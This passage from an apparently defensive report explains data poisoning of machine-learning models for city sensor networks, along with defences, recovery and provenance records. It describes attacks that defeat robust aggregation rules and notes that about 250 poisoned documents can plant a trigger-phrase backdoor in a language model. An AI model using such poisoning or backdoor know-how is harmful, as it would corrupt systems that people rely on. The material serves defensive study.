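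The city wouldn't know how many readings were false, so it would have to give TRIM an estimate. In *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*, Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020) added 4% false data to three datasets and ran TRIM with estimates from 0 to 10%. Low estimates left false examples in the data and high ones removed useful examples, so both increased the error. If the city assumed 4% when nobody had attacked it, TRIM would discard about 34,000 of the year's 876,000 readings. It would discard those that fitted the model worst, probably including many from when smoke arrives.

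Müller and colleagues' iTrim searches for the right share automatically, and they report that it worked well on 26 datasets. They also found that a defence can do badly against one attack and well against another. When they added 2% of false records to data on doses of the blood thinner warfarin, the median error of seven models rose by 29%, but the error of Huber regression, an older method that limits the influence of large errors, rose by less than 1%. In Jagielski and colleagues' experiments, Huber regression had done up to 1,295 times worse than TRIM.

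### Splitting the data and taking a vote

A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack below a certain size can change a given prediction, whatever the attacker knows. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) gets this proof by splitting the training data into parts, training a separate model on each, and letting the models vote. A fixed formula assigns each example to a part using only the example's own content, so an attacker can't move an example to a different part by adding others.

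Suppose the city splits its data into 50 parts and trains a model on each, and 38 models predict an alert while 12 predict none. Adding one false example changes one part, and therefore at most one vote. Twelve false examples could narrow the result to 26 to 24, and a thirteenth could tie it, so the alert is guaranteed only against up to 12 added examples. Altering an existing example may change two parts, because the old version is removed from one and the new version may be added to another, so the guarantee covers only six altered examples.

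The guarantee also covers backdoors, as long as the trigger has no effect without poisoned training data. But it only guarantees that the prediction stays the same, and the original prediction may be wrong.

The main drawback is lower accuracy, because each model learns from so little data. The last column of the table shows how many added or removed training images the defence could withstand for at least half of the test images.

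| Images | Parts | Accuracy without an attack | Changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 95.85% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 93.36% | 509 |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 89.20% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 55.90% | 4 |
| Animals and vehicles | 50 | 70.16% | 9 |
| Animals and vehicles | 250 | 55.65% | 5 |

The digits are easy enough for a model to learn from a few dozen examples. For the animals and vehicles, the guarantee covers 9 changes among 50,000 images, or less than 0.02%. Splitting the data into more parts weakens the guarantee because the models' predictions no longer agree.

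The guarantee is much stronger if the attacker can change only the labels. All the models can then learn general features from every image, and only the labels need to be split. With the labels split into 1,000 parts, this version classified 89% of the animals and vehicles correctly and withstood 392 changed labels. The city could use it for volunteers' labels on photographs of smoke, but only if the photographs were genuine.

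Training many small networks can take less time than training one large one. In *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Wang and Feizi (2023) made each network narrower as they split the training data into more parts. Training 16 small networks took 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 hours for one large network. But classifying 50,000 images took 119 seconds instead of 15, because every network has to process every input. The slower classification could be a problem for a battery-powered device.

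Recent research suggests that the defence may not need to split the training data into as many parts. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) calculates how many changed labels each model can withstand before its vote changes, instead of assuming that one changed label is enough. When the individual models were robust, a few parts gave stronger guarantees than many. The exact calculation works only for very wide neural networks, so it doesn't yet cover most models in use.

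Voting can also work against attacks that the proof doesn't cover. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) tested an attack meant to make a language model bring up a chosen subject in its answers. With 10% of the training data poisoned, the attack for one subject succeeded 35.7% of the time against a single model and 1.49% of the time against a vote among 20 models. All 20 parts of the training data probably contained poisoned examples, so the simple counting argument would have provided no guarantee.

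For connected devices, the biggest limitation is that the proof covers a given number of poisoned examples rather than compromised devices. If the city assigned each of sensor 41's 8,760 yearly readings to a part separately, the sensor could affect all 50 parts. The city could instead put all of a sensor's data in one part, with two sensors per part. A vote of 38 to 12 would then withstand 12 compromised sensors. But each model would be trained on data from only two streets, and it could not use readings from sensors in other parts as inputs. The proof also holds only if the attacker cannot register new devices, since these could affect more parts.

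Wang and Feizi describe another defence, which splits the data by time and trains each model on a different period. This protects against attacks that are short or began recently, but it wouldn't help against a factory owner who tampers all year. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) looks for guarantees in a harder case, where a model learns continuously and the attacker can watch it and adapt.

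### Combining updates from many devices

In federated learning, a server sends the current model to the devices. Each device trains it on its own data and returns an update, which is a list of changes to the model's parameters. The server averages the updates, applies the result to the model and starts another round.

A compromised device can train on false data or invent an update of any size. The server can't check the data behind the update because the system is designed to keep that data private. Some systems also use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that shows the server only the sum of the updates, so the server can't examine any single device's update either.

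If the server can see each update, it can replace the average with a rule that limits the effect of extreme values. The median takes the middle value of each parameter. A trimmed mean discards the highest and lowest values before averaging. Krum, which Peva Blanchard and colleagues proposed in 2017, selects one whole update that is close to many others. If there are n updates and the server expects f malicious ones, Krum gives each update this score and selects the one with the lowest:

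*score = sum of the squared distances to the n − f − 2 nearest other updates*

Suppose ten devices each send an update for one parameter. Eight send 1 and two attackers send 50. With f set to 2, Krum scores each update by adding up its squared distances to the six nearest other updates. An update of 1 scores 0 because seven others are identical to it. An update of 50 has one identical neighbour and five at a distance of 49, so it scores 5 × 49², or 12,005.

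Now suppose that nobody is attacking, but two of the ten devices are in the valley where people burn wood, and their genuine data produces an update of 6.

| Rule | Two attackers send 50 | Two valley devices send 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10.8 | 2 |
| Median | 1 | 1 |
| Trimmed mean, without the two highest and two lowest | 1 | 1 |
| Krum | 1 | 1 |
| Mean, with every update capped at 2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

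The median, the trimmed mean and Krum stop the attack, but they prevent the model from learning anything from the valley. The server receives eight similar updates and two that are far away, whether those two come from honest valley devices or from attackers. Capping the updates is a compromise that gives the valley and the attackers the same limited influence. The city could compare the valley's devices only with one another, but then an attacker would need to control only a majority of the devices there.

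Attackers can also send updates close to the honest ones. Suppose the eight honest devices send values from 0.6 to 1.4, with a median of 1, and the two attackers send 0.6. The median of all ten might fall to 0.95, which looks harmless but can add up over hundreds of rounds. Gilad Baruch, Moran Baruch and Yoav Goldberg showed in 2019 that small, coordinated changes like this could defeat both Krum and the trimmed mean when 20% of the participants were malicious.

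### Federated learning on connected devices

Valerian Rey and colleagues tested these rules in 2022 on N-BaIoT, a record of network traffic from nine household devices that Wulnye and colleagues also used. Participants jointly trained a model to detect malware. With ordinary averaging, even one malicious participant could badly damage the model. The median and similar rules helped considerably but did not make the system fully robust.

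Poisoned data can also come through honest participants. Thien Duc Nguyen and colleagues showed in 2020 that hacked household devices could send small amounts of attack traffic through honest gateways, which then learned to treat it as normal. A rule designed to detect dishonest gateways could miss this attack, because the gateways follow the procedure correctly and many may send similar updates.

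Another approach is to monitor the devices' hardware. *Practical Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence with Human Oversight* (Ottun, 2025) presents AntiVenom, which looks for irregularities in device performance measures and flags them for a person to review. The server doesn't need to see the training data. The experiments used images poisoned by blurring. False sensor readings might be harder to detect this way, because training on a reading of 12 takes about as much computation as training on a reading of 40.

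### How realistic are the attacks?

In 2022 Virat Shejwalkar, Amir Houmansadr, Peter Kairouz and Daniel Ramage argued that researchers had greatly exaggerated the threat to large federated systems. Many experiments gave the attacker 20% or more of the participants. In a system with a billion phones, 1% would be ten million, and each training round uses only a small sample of all the phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues considered shares of about 0.1% or less more realistic. At those levels, the attacks they tested did little damage even with ordinary averaging, and defences that need little computation, such as capping the size of updates, were enough.

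Xiaoyu Cao and Neil Gong replied the same year that an attacker doesn't need to hack real phones if the system accepts fake ones. In their Sybil attack on the training process, simulated devices all pushed the model towards a bad model chosen in advance, and significantly reduced its accuracy even when the server capped the updates. In 2025 Yueqi Xie, Minghong Fang and Gong described a stronger version in which the fake devices push in the same direction every round, so their effects don't cancel out. It defeated several leading defences without knowledge of the honest devices' data.

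Both sides may be right about different systems. Shejwalkar and colleagues' argument is strong for a keyboard app that can verify its users' phones, and weaker for a service that anyone can join. A city with 100 sensors can take little reassurance from it, because someone who hacks four of them controls 4% of the network. They also studied attacks that reduce general accuracy rather than backdoor attacks, which can work with far less influence.

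### Asking a language model to correct the labels

Mithsara and colleagues tested whether language models could find and correct false labels on data from phones and watches. They took short recordings of activities such as walking and sitting, gave each a wrong label, and prompted GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini to check step by step whether the label fitted the measurements. If a model flagged the label as implausible, it suggested another. The ranges in the table cover three datasets.

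| Model | Examples shown for each activity | Wrong labels detected | Detected labels that the model corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | none | 83–97% | 13–28% |
| Gemini | none | 90–97% | 16–32% |
| GPT-4 | none | 97–100% | 83–97% |
| All three | three | 100% | 100% |

The detection rates are weak evidence that the models can tell false labels from correct ones, because every label in the test was wrong. A program that called every label false would also have scored 100%. The experiment didn't measure how often the models reject correct labels, which matters most when nearly all the data is genuine.

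The correction rates are better evidence, but each comes from at most 30 cases, and at least one is too high. With one example per activity, GPT-4 relabelled a recording of someone climbing stairs as walking, yet the paper reports a perfect score for GPT-4 on that dataset.

A much simpler method, which gives each recording the most common label among similar recordings, did equally well on two of the three datasets. It corrected every label in those two but only 63% in the third. It took about a hundredth of a second, compared with 12 to 25 seconds for GPT-4, and didn't send personal data to another company. However, it needed 40,915 trusted training samples for each activity, whereas the language models needed only a few examples, so they could be useful for a new kind of sensor with hardly any labelled data. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are several generations old, so current models might do better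 without examples.

### Training on deliberately poisoned examples

Wulnye and colleagues recommend adversarial training for models that detect intrusions, but they did not test it. Nwokoye and colleagues tested it on models that learn continuously from the network traffic of connected devices. For every batch of training data, they created extra examples by applying the same kind of attack they were defending against, then trained the model on the batch and the extra examples together. The next table shows the F1 scores of the ensemble they identify as most robust against flipped labels.

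| Share of labels flipped by the attacker | Without the defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.911 | 0.124 |
| 40% | 0.391 | 0.191 |
| 100% | 0.049 | 0.904 |

The defence did very well when every label was false, but it ruined the model when there was no attack and made a 40% attack worse. This is probably because there were only two labels, so the defence corrected labels that the attacker had already flipped but made correct labels wrong. The defence is impractical because it works only when all the training labels are wrong. Giving every record the most common label would have scored 0.914, more than the defended model's best result.

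The defence worked better against random noise in the measurements. It raised another ensemble's score from 0.709 to 0.921 when 40% of the examples contained noise, but made almost no difference when all of them did.

### After discovering an attack

The quickest response to an attack is rollback, which means restoring an older version of the model. Suppose the city discovers in September that the factory owner has been tampering with sensor 41 since March. It can restore February's forecaster the same day, if it kept a copy. That model doesn't reflect changes since February, such as a new bus route, but it can issue alerts while the city trains a replacement. Rollback depends on knowing when the attack began, because if the false readings had been drifting slowly since January, February's model would be poisoned too.

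Retraining from scratch without the false data is the most reliable repair. The city also has to recalculate everything it derived from that data, including the limits of its fault detectors and any corrections to neighbouring sensors. Otherwise, those old values could bring the error back into the retrained model.

Splitting the training data reduces the computation needed for retraining. In 2021, Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a system that trains separate models on separate parts of the data, so that deleting an example means retraining only the model that used it. If the city keeps each sensor's data in a single part out of 50, removing sensor 41's data means retraining one model. All 50 must be retrained if that sensor's readings are scattered over all the parts.

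Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of certain examples from a trained model without fully retraining it, usually by adjusting its parameters. This is attractive for large models, but it has worked poorly against poisoning. In 2024, Martin Pawelczyk and colleagues tested several unlearning methods against different kinds of poisoning, including backdoors. None reliably removed the effects, even when given the poisoned examples and ample computing time.

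Finding all the false examples is also hard. Shashwat Goel and colleagues found the same year that most methods, including retraining from scratch, needed a list of most of the manipulated data to work. In the language-model experiments with trigger phrases, 250 poisoned documents were enough to create a backdoor. If an attacker had planted 500 and the developer found half, the other 250 would remain in the training data, and retraining on it could recreate the backdoor.

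In federated learning, the server can't delete false records because it never received them. It can exclude the compromised devices and restart the training, but the honest devices then have to repeat all their work. In 2022 Cao and colleagues proposed FedRecover, which stores every device's past updates and uses them to estimate what the honest devices would have sent if the attackers had never taken part. The devices need to calculate real updates only occasionally to keep the estimates accurate. The server has to store a large history, and it must still identify the compromised devices.

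## What can provenance records prove?

After discovering that someone tampered with sensor 41, the example city needs to know which datasets contain the sensor's readings and which models were trained on those readings. Provenance, the record of the data's history, provides that information. Cryptography can make this record very hard to change unnoticed, but the first entry may still be false.

### One reading, from the sensor to the model

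Suppose a sensor sends a reading every minute. Each message contains the value, the time, a sequence number and a digital signature. The signature is a number the sensor calculates from the rest of the message and a private key, which is a secret stored in the device. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but producing a valid one without the private key is practically impossible. If someone changes a reading from 44 to 14 in transit, the check fails.

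A gateway on a nearby roof checks each message's signature and sequence number. An attacker could record a clean-air message and send it again on a smoky day. The signature would still be valid, but the repeated sequence number would reveal the replay. Gaps in the sequence also reveal lost readings. When the link dropped for twenty minutes on the damp morning, the gateway could have recorded that only 40 of 60 readings arrived.

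A valid signature proves that someone with sensor 41's key signed exactly this message. It doesn't prove that the reading was accurate, since damp air could have inflated it before the device signed it. The signature stays valid if someone moves the sensor indoors or ties a bag over its inlet. The time in the message is only as accurate as the device's clock. A thief who copies the key can sign invented readings anywhere. If one party can register many keys, signatures don't stop a Sybil attack.

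The city can check the device's software by remote attestation, which relies on hashes. A hash is a short code calculated from data of any size. SHA-256, a common method, always produces a 32-byte hash. The same data always gives the same hash, a tiny change gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. To check the software, the city sends the device a random number. A protected chip signs that number together with a hash of the software loaded at startup, and the city compares this hash with the approved version's hash. The random number prevents the device from reusing an old answer.

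Attestation proves which software the device loaded, but the approved software may still have a flaw that an attacker exploits after startup.

Hashes also link the stored records. If every record includes the hash of the previous record, changing a reading from March breaks the link to the next one. A database administrator could repair the links by recalculating every later hash, so the city should regularly give the latest hash to someone outside the administrator's control.

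A Merkle tree reduces a whole day's records to one hash. The software hashes each record, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash, the root, remains. For four records it is:

*root = hash(hash(hash A, hash B), hash(hash C, hash D))*

To prove that record C is in the tree, the city supplies the hash of D and the combined hash of A and B. Anyone who has C and the root can then recalculate the root and check that it matches. For a day's 2,400 hourly records, the proof needs at most 12 hashes, or 384 bytes, and the other readings stay private. The proof shows that C was in the set when the city published the root, but the set may already have contained false readings or lacked true ones.

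Next, the city's software averages the forty readings to 44, multiplies by 0.8 and stores 35. The log entry for this step holds the hashes of the input and output, the program version, the correction factor and the signature of the responsible engineer. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), the full text of the joint advice that CISA announced, recommends a similar practice in which the source signs the original data, whoever changes it signs the revision, and every lasting change is added as a new entry instead of overwriting the old one. Anyone can then rerun the city's program and confirm that 44 becomes 35. The true value was 40, so the log proves that the arithmetic was correct but not that the correction suited an hour with missing minutes.

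Finally, the city hashes the finished dataset, calls it version 7 and trains the forecaster on it. The training log contains the hashes of the dataset, the training program and the resulting model. The guidance also advises checking the database's certificate at the start of training and stopping for a full audit if the check fails.

The connection between a dataset and a model is the hardest to prove. A signed training log shows who claimed that the model was trained on version 7 of the dataset, but not whether the claim is true. A checker could retrain the model, but random starting points and small differences between processors can lead to different parameters. In 2021 Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed that trainers save intermediate versions of a model so that a checker can repeat selected steps. The next year Rui Zhang and colleagues showed how to forge this evidence with much less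 computation than honest training requires.

### A common vocabulary

Records from different organisations are easier to combine if they use the same terms. Moreau and Missier (2013), in *PROV-DM*, set out a vocabulary that the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) adopted as a standard. It has three basic types. An entity, as Dublin Core summarises it, is "a physical, digital, or conceptual thing with fixed aspects". An activity acts on entities over a period of time, and an agent bears some responsibility for what happens. The documentation of prov, a Python software library, lists the relations that join them, including these four:

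- Dataset version 7 *wasGeneratedBy* the March cleaning run.
- The March cleaning run *used* the raw March readings.
- Dataset version 7 *wasDerivedFrom* the raw March readings.
- The March cleaning run *wasAssociatedWith* the engineer.

Because an entity has "fixed aspects," the city has to treat each version of Sensor 41's data as a separate entity. The data changes every minute, so a record that a model used "Sensor 41's data" is too vague to be useful.

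PROV provides a format for provenance records but doesn't prevent people from falsifying them. Its companion rules can catch some impossible histories, such as a cleaning run that used a file before anything had created it, but they can't detect an invented history that is plausible.

The records should also describe the device. Perez-Castillo, Carretero and colleagues (2018), in *DAQUA-MASS*, distinguish the reading from details such as its timestamp, device model, sensor model and manufacturer. If a design flaw turns up in one product line, the city can use the sensor model to identify other devices to inspect.

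### Calibration records and dataset documentation

Showing that a reading is accurate requires evidence from outside the digital chain. In metrology, a measurement is traceable if an unbroken series of documented comparisons connects it to a reference standard, with a stated uncertainty at each step. The reference method for measuring fine particles is to weigh what a filter has collected from a known volume of air, so its results can be traced to standards of mass and air flow. The city compares its reference stations with that method, and the lamp-post sensors with the stations.

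Uncertainty grows with each calibration step. If independent errors have a typical size of 2 micrograms at the reference station and 3 in the comparison with sensor 41, the combined uncertainty is √(2² + 3²), or about 3.6. This figure applies to the sensor on the day of the comparison. If the sensor drifts by 6 micrograms over the following year, the certificate will still give 3.6, so the record needs a date and a limit on how long the calibration remains valid.

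A good calibration record might have prompted someone to check the faulty analyser in Manchester, because it would have shown that the instrument was last calibrated when it was in York. It would not have revealed the broken component. The problem is more basic for small sensors, which may have nothing to be compared with between visits from a technician. Scholl, Spiegler and colleagues (2023) note in *An Integrated Framework for Data Quality Fusion in Embedded Sensor Systems* that such systems usually have no calibrated reference on board.

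Dataset documentation can record information that signatures on individual readings can't, such as which readings are missing. In 2018 Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed "datasheets for datasets", a set of questions about why someone made a dataset, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, and which uses suit it. The city's datasheet could state that the valley has no sensors and that the app's users chose to take part. A developer elsewhere couldn't otherwise know this, because the signatures on the existing readings would all be valid. But datasheets depend on the writer's honesty and knowledge. For example, an engineer who hasn't noticed that people burn wood in the valley won't list the valley as a gap.

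### Photographs of smoke

Residents' photographs can carry content credentials, which are signed records of an image's origin and edits. The NSA guidance recommends them but quotes a warning that they don't by themselves show whether the content is "true". For example, a camera can sign a photograph of a screen that shows a fire in another country.

Cameras can also mistakenly sign images they didn't take, even when the cryptography works. In 2025 the photographer Adam Horshack found that a Nikon camera's multiple-exposure mode could put a valid credential on a picture from another source. Nikon suspended the service and revoked its certificates. A missing credential is weak evidence of forgery, because many apps and websites remove credentials from genuine photographs.

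Hashes are especially useful if the city trains its smoke classifier on photographs from the web. Large image datasets often consist of links, and some of the linked web addresses have expired. Anyone who buys an expired address can replace the picture. According to the same guidance, an attacker could often buy enough addresses to poison a dataset effectively for about $1,000, and in some cases for $60. If the dataset's creator published a hash of each original picture, users can reject replacements, but they will also lose pictures that a website has merely resized.

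A hash cannot reveal false material that was added before the hash was calculated. Wikipedia publishes copies of its pages at known times, so an attacker can insert a false statement just before a page is copied and have it included in the official version. Users who check that version against its hash would find a match, even though the page contains a false statement. The guidance suggests copying pages in random order, or freezing them long enough for someone to review recent changes.

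### What a distributed ledger adds

A distributed ledger is a record that several parties hold copies of and add to by an agreed procedure. Suppose the city, the factory near sensor 41 and a residents' group each have a copy of the daily roots. If the city changes March's readings in June, the other two can show that the new readings don't match the roots. This is useful in a dispute because no party has to trust another's database.

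The ledger would preserve false data equally well. If the factory owner tied a bag over the sensor in March, all three copies contain the same false clean-air reading. The parties can add a correction later, but they need other evidence to know that one is necessary. A ledger also gives little protection if one party secretly controls most of the copies.

Ledgers are slow and waste electricity when anonymous computers compete to add entries, but three known parties don't need that competition. In 2018 Elli Androulaki and colleagues measured more than 3,500 transactions a second with Hyperledger Fabric, a ledger for known participants, and the city would need to add only one root a day.

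The city may not need a ledger for one root a day. From 1995 the company Surety printed a hash of its customers' records in the *New York Times* every week, so anyone with an old newspaper could detect later changes to the records. Emailing the root to the factory and the residents' group would have a similar effect. A full ledger makes more sense when several organisations add data and none of them can run the system for the rest.

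### The cost on small devices

Signatures use energy, time and radio capacity. Toussaint and Ding point out that battery-powered devices must divide a small supply of power among collecting, processing and sending data, so protecting the data leaves less power for collecting it.

In 2005 Arvinderpal Wander and colleagues measured 22.8 millijoules for one elliptic-curve signature on a simple 8-bit processor. Signing once an hour would use about 200 joules a year, and signing once a minute would use about 12,000, roughly the energy in an alkaline AA battery. RSA, an older type of signature, used 304 millijoules, 13 times as much. Even that may not matter for an air-quality sensor, because one with a fan that draws 0.3 watts uses 18 joules a minute. The energy used for signing matters much more for a thermometer that has to last ten years on one battery.

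The delay is short on more recent hardware. In 2015, Michael Düll and colleagues ran the main calculation in a modern elliptic-curve method in about 3.6 million processor cycles on a small 32-bit chip, which takes 75 milliseconds at 48 megahertz.

Signature size can be a bigger obstacle. The guidance recommends signatures that would resist a future quantum computer, and these are much longer. The last column of the table is based on LoRaWAN, a long-range radio system for small devices, at its slowest European setting, which allows 51 bytes of data per message.

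| Signature | Size | Storage for 876,000 hourly readings | Messages needed to send one signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ed25519, an elliptic-curve method | 64 bytes | 56 megabytes | 2 |
| ML-DSA-44, a quantum-resistant method | 2,420 bytes | 2.1 gigabytes | 48 |

The storage needed is manageable in both cases, but sending 48 messages per reading would be impractical. The city could use short signatures on the sensors and have a mains-powered computer add a quantum-resistant signature to each day's Merkle root. These daily signatures would take up less than a megabyte a year.

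A message authentication code is an alternative that takes less computation because it needs no elliptic-curve arithmetic. The sensor and gateway both calculate this short code from the message and a shared secret key. But because they share the key, the gateway could forge the sensor's readings, and an outsider couldn't tell which of the two had produced a message.

Scholl and colleagues explain that devices often have to send summaries instead of raw measurements because their power and bandwidth are limited. A signature on an hourly average proves nothing about the sixty readings used to calculate it.

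### Finding every model that used a faulty sensor

Provenance is most useful when something has gone wrong. Suppose a technician finds that sensor 41 read 20% too low from March through August. The city looks up the readings with that key and those dates, then follows the *wasDerivedFrom* relations forward to the cleaned datasets and then to the models.

The list may be longer than expected. If the city trains a new forecaster at the end of each month on the previous twelve months of data, the faulty readings affect 17 forecasters, from the one trained in March to the one trained in July of the following year, whose data still includes the previous August. Without the records, the city might repair the sensor and assume that the next forecaster would be sound.

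The NSA advises tracking training data through successive generations of models, because a model built on a compromised one can inherit the problem. The city can use the same records to find any corrections to neighbouring sensors that relied on sensor 41, and to identify which older forecaster it can safely restore.

A forward search finds only the uses that were recorded. If a researcher copied the data into a spreadsheet in May and trained a model on that copy, the search will find the download but not the model. Toussaint and Ding warn that training data becomes harder to track as projects grow and datasets come to depend on one another. The search also shows where the readings went but not how much harm they did. Sensor 41 supplies 1% of the readings, so nearly every model in the city may be on the list. To decide which to replace first, the city would have to test each model's forecasts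 at the depot. In federated learning, the server never receives the readings, so only the devices can record which readings were used in training.

### The price for contributors

The details that make a report traceable also expose the person who sent it. If a resident's phone signs each smoke report with the same key, the city builds a lasting, verifiable record of where that person was and when. Removing names is not enough to hide the person's identity. In 2013, Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues studied phone records of 1.5 million people and found that four places and times could single out 95% of them.

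Toussaint and Ding ask whether people whose phones leave a data trail through a city can later erase it. An append-only record, such as a blockchain, makes that difficult, and storing hashes instead of the data helps less than it seems. If the city publishes the hash of "resident 512, 9 March, rating 2", anyone who knows the format can hash all five possible ratings and see which matches. Adding a long random number to each entry before hashing prevents this. The city can then keep the rating and the random number in an ordinary database and delete both on request, after which the published hash reveals almost nothing. In draft guidelines from April 2025, the European Data Protection Board advised against storing personal data on a blockchain where this would conflict with data protection principles.

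Once the rating is erased, nobody can recheck a model trained on it, although the log can still show that the model used a deleted entry.

Residents could instead change their keys every month, which breaks up the trail. But a new key has no reputation, and a liar could change keys to escape a bad reputation. Group signatures are a compromise. They prove that some registered resident signed a report without revealing which one. In some versions, an official can identify the signer if necessary, so residents have to trust that official.

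None of this matters much for sensors on lamp posts, so the city can keep full records for its own devices and far less detailed ones for people.

### Guidance and law in December 2026

Much of the official material on data security is voluntary, and several of the binding rules don't apply yet.

| Document | Binding? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI data security guidance from the US and allied agencies | No | Published in May 2025 |
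| NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning | No | Final version published in March 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 10 | Yes, for high-risk systems | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, reporting duties | Yes, for manufacturers | In force since 11 September 2026 |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, product requirements | Yes, mainly for manufacturers | Apply from 11 December 2027 |

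The May 2025 guidance is the most specific about provenance. Besides signatures and hashes, it recommends a signed, append-only database of changes, so that no single party can manipulate the data undetected. CISA encourages US federal agencies, defence companies and operators of critical infrastructure to follow it. The guidance also suggests that slow changes in a system's performance probably come from natural drift and abrupt ones from an attack. This advice is risky because the effect of an attacker shifting readings a little before each retraining, as in the experiments on industrial detectors, would look like drift.

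NIST's taxonomy is instead meant to give people who work on attacks and defences a common language. It can help the city write a contract that distinguishes poisoning from evasion, but NIST describes the guidelines as voluntary.

Article 10 of the EU AI Act covers training data for high-risk systems. According to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, developers must have suitable practices for handling the data's origin, cleaning, labelling and gaps, as well as assumptions about what it measures. They must also look for bias, especially where a system's output influences its later input, as it did with the pollution van. Datasets must be "sufficiently representative" and suit the place where people will use the system. The page's summary says data must be free of errors, but the binding text requires this only "to the best extent possible".

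Article 10 doesn't mention signatures, hashes or ledgers, so a developer could try to comply with careful written records alone. A dataset with valid signatures throughout could still fail the representativeness test if it included no sensors in the valley.

These duties were due to start in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as critical infrastructure and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems in use before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The city's forecaster probably isn't high-risk, since the listed uses in education cover matters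 such as admissions and exams rather than ventilation. A model that controls traffic or the electricity supply could be high-risk.

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act (2024) applies to connected products, so it would cover the sensors themselves. Manufacturers will have to protect stored and transmitted data against unauthorised changes and have their products report corrupted data. Products must also log relevant activity, including access to data and changes to it, though users can opt out. Manufacturers will have to balance this logging against a separate rule that limits products to the data they need.

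Only the reporting duties apply so far. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page says that a manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product, and a full notification within 72 hours. NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) confirms that these duties began on 11 September. They also cover products that were on the market before the other rules apply. The manufacturer would have to report an attacker who used a software flaw to change sensor 41's readings, but not a factory owner who changed them with a plastic bag. The Commission has also published more than 80 pages of guidance, which Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) describes as non-binding but likely to influence the authorities.

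Privacy and data-sharing law may also change. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reported in summer 2026 that proposed amendments to the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and Data Act were still under negotiation.

### How many organisations keep such records?

The best figures on adoption concern datasets for language and other general AI models. In 2023 Shayne Longpre and colleagues examined more than 1,800 text datasets and found that popular hosting sites omitted the licence for over 70% of them. In 2024 Xinyu Yang, Weixin Liang and James Zou studied 7,433 dataset descriptions on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. All the recommended sections were filled in for 86% of the 100 most downloaded datasets, compared with 7.9% of those with no downloads. This may be because popular datasets attract better documentation or because good documentation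 attracts users.

Content credentials are spreading faster because manufacturers can switch them on for everyone. Google's Pixel 10 phones, which went on sale in 2025, attach them to every photograph taken with the built-in camera app.

Shared ledgers have had more trouble. TradeLens, which IBM and the shipping company Maersk launched in 2018, recorded shipping documents and sensor data such as container temperatures. The technology worked, but a ledger for parties who distrust each other is useful only if they join, and too few others in the industry had been willing to cooperate. IBM and Maersk announced in 2022 that they would close TradeLens for that reason.

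There is much less evidence on sensor networks. The nearest recent figure concerns awareness of the law rather than use of provenance. Greenbone's *The September 2026 CRA Deadline* (2026) cites a survey by two open-source software organisations in which 66% of software producers were unfamiliar with the Cyber Resilience Act, up from the year before. Greenbone sells security products and has an interest in alarming readers, but it did not conduct the survey.
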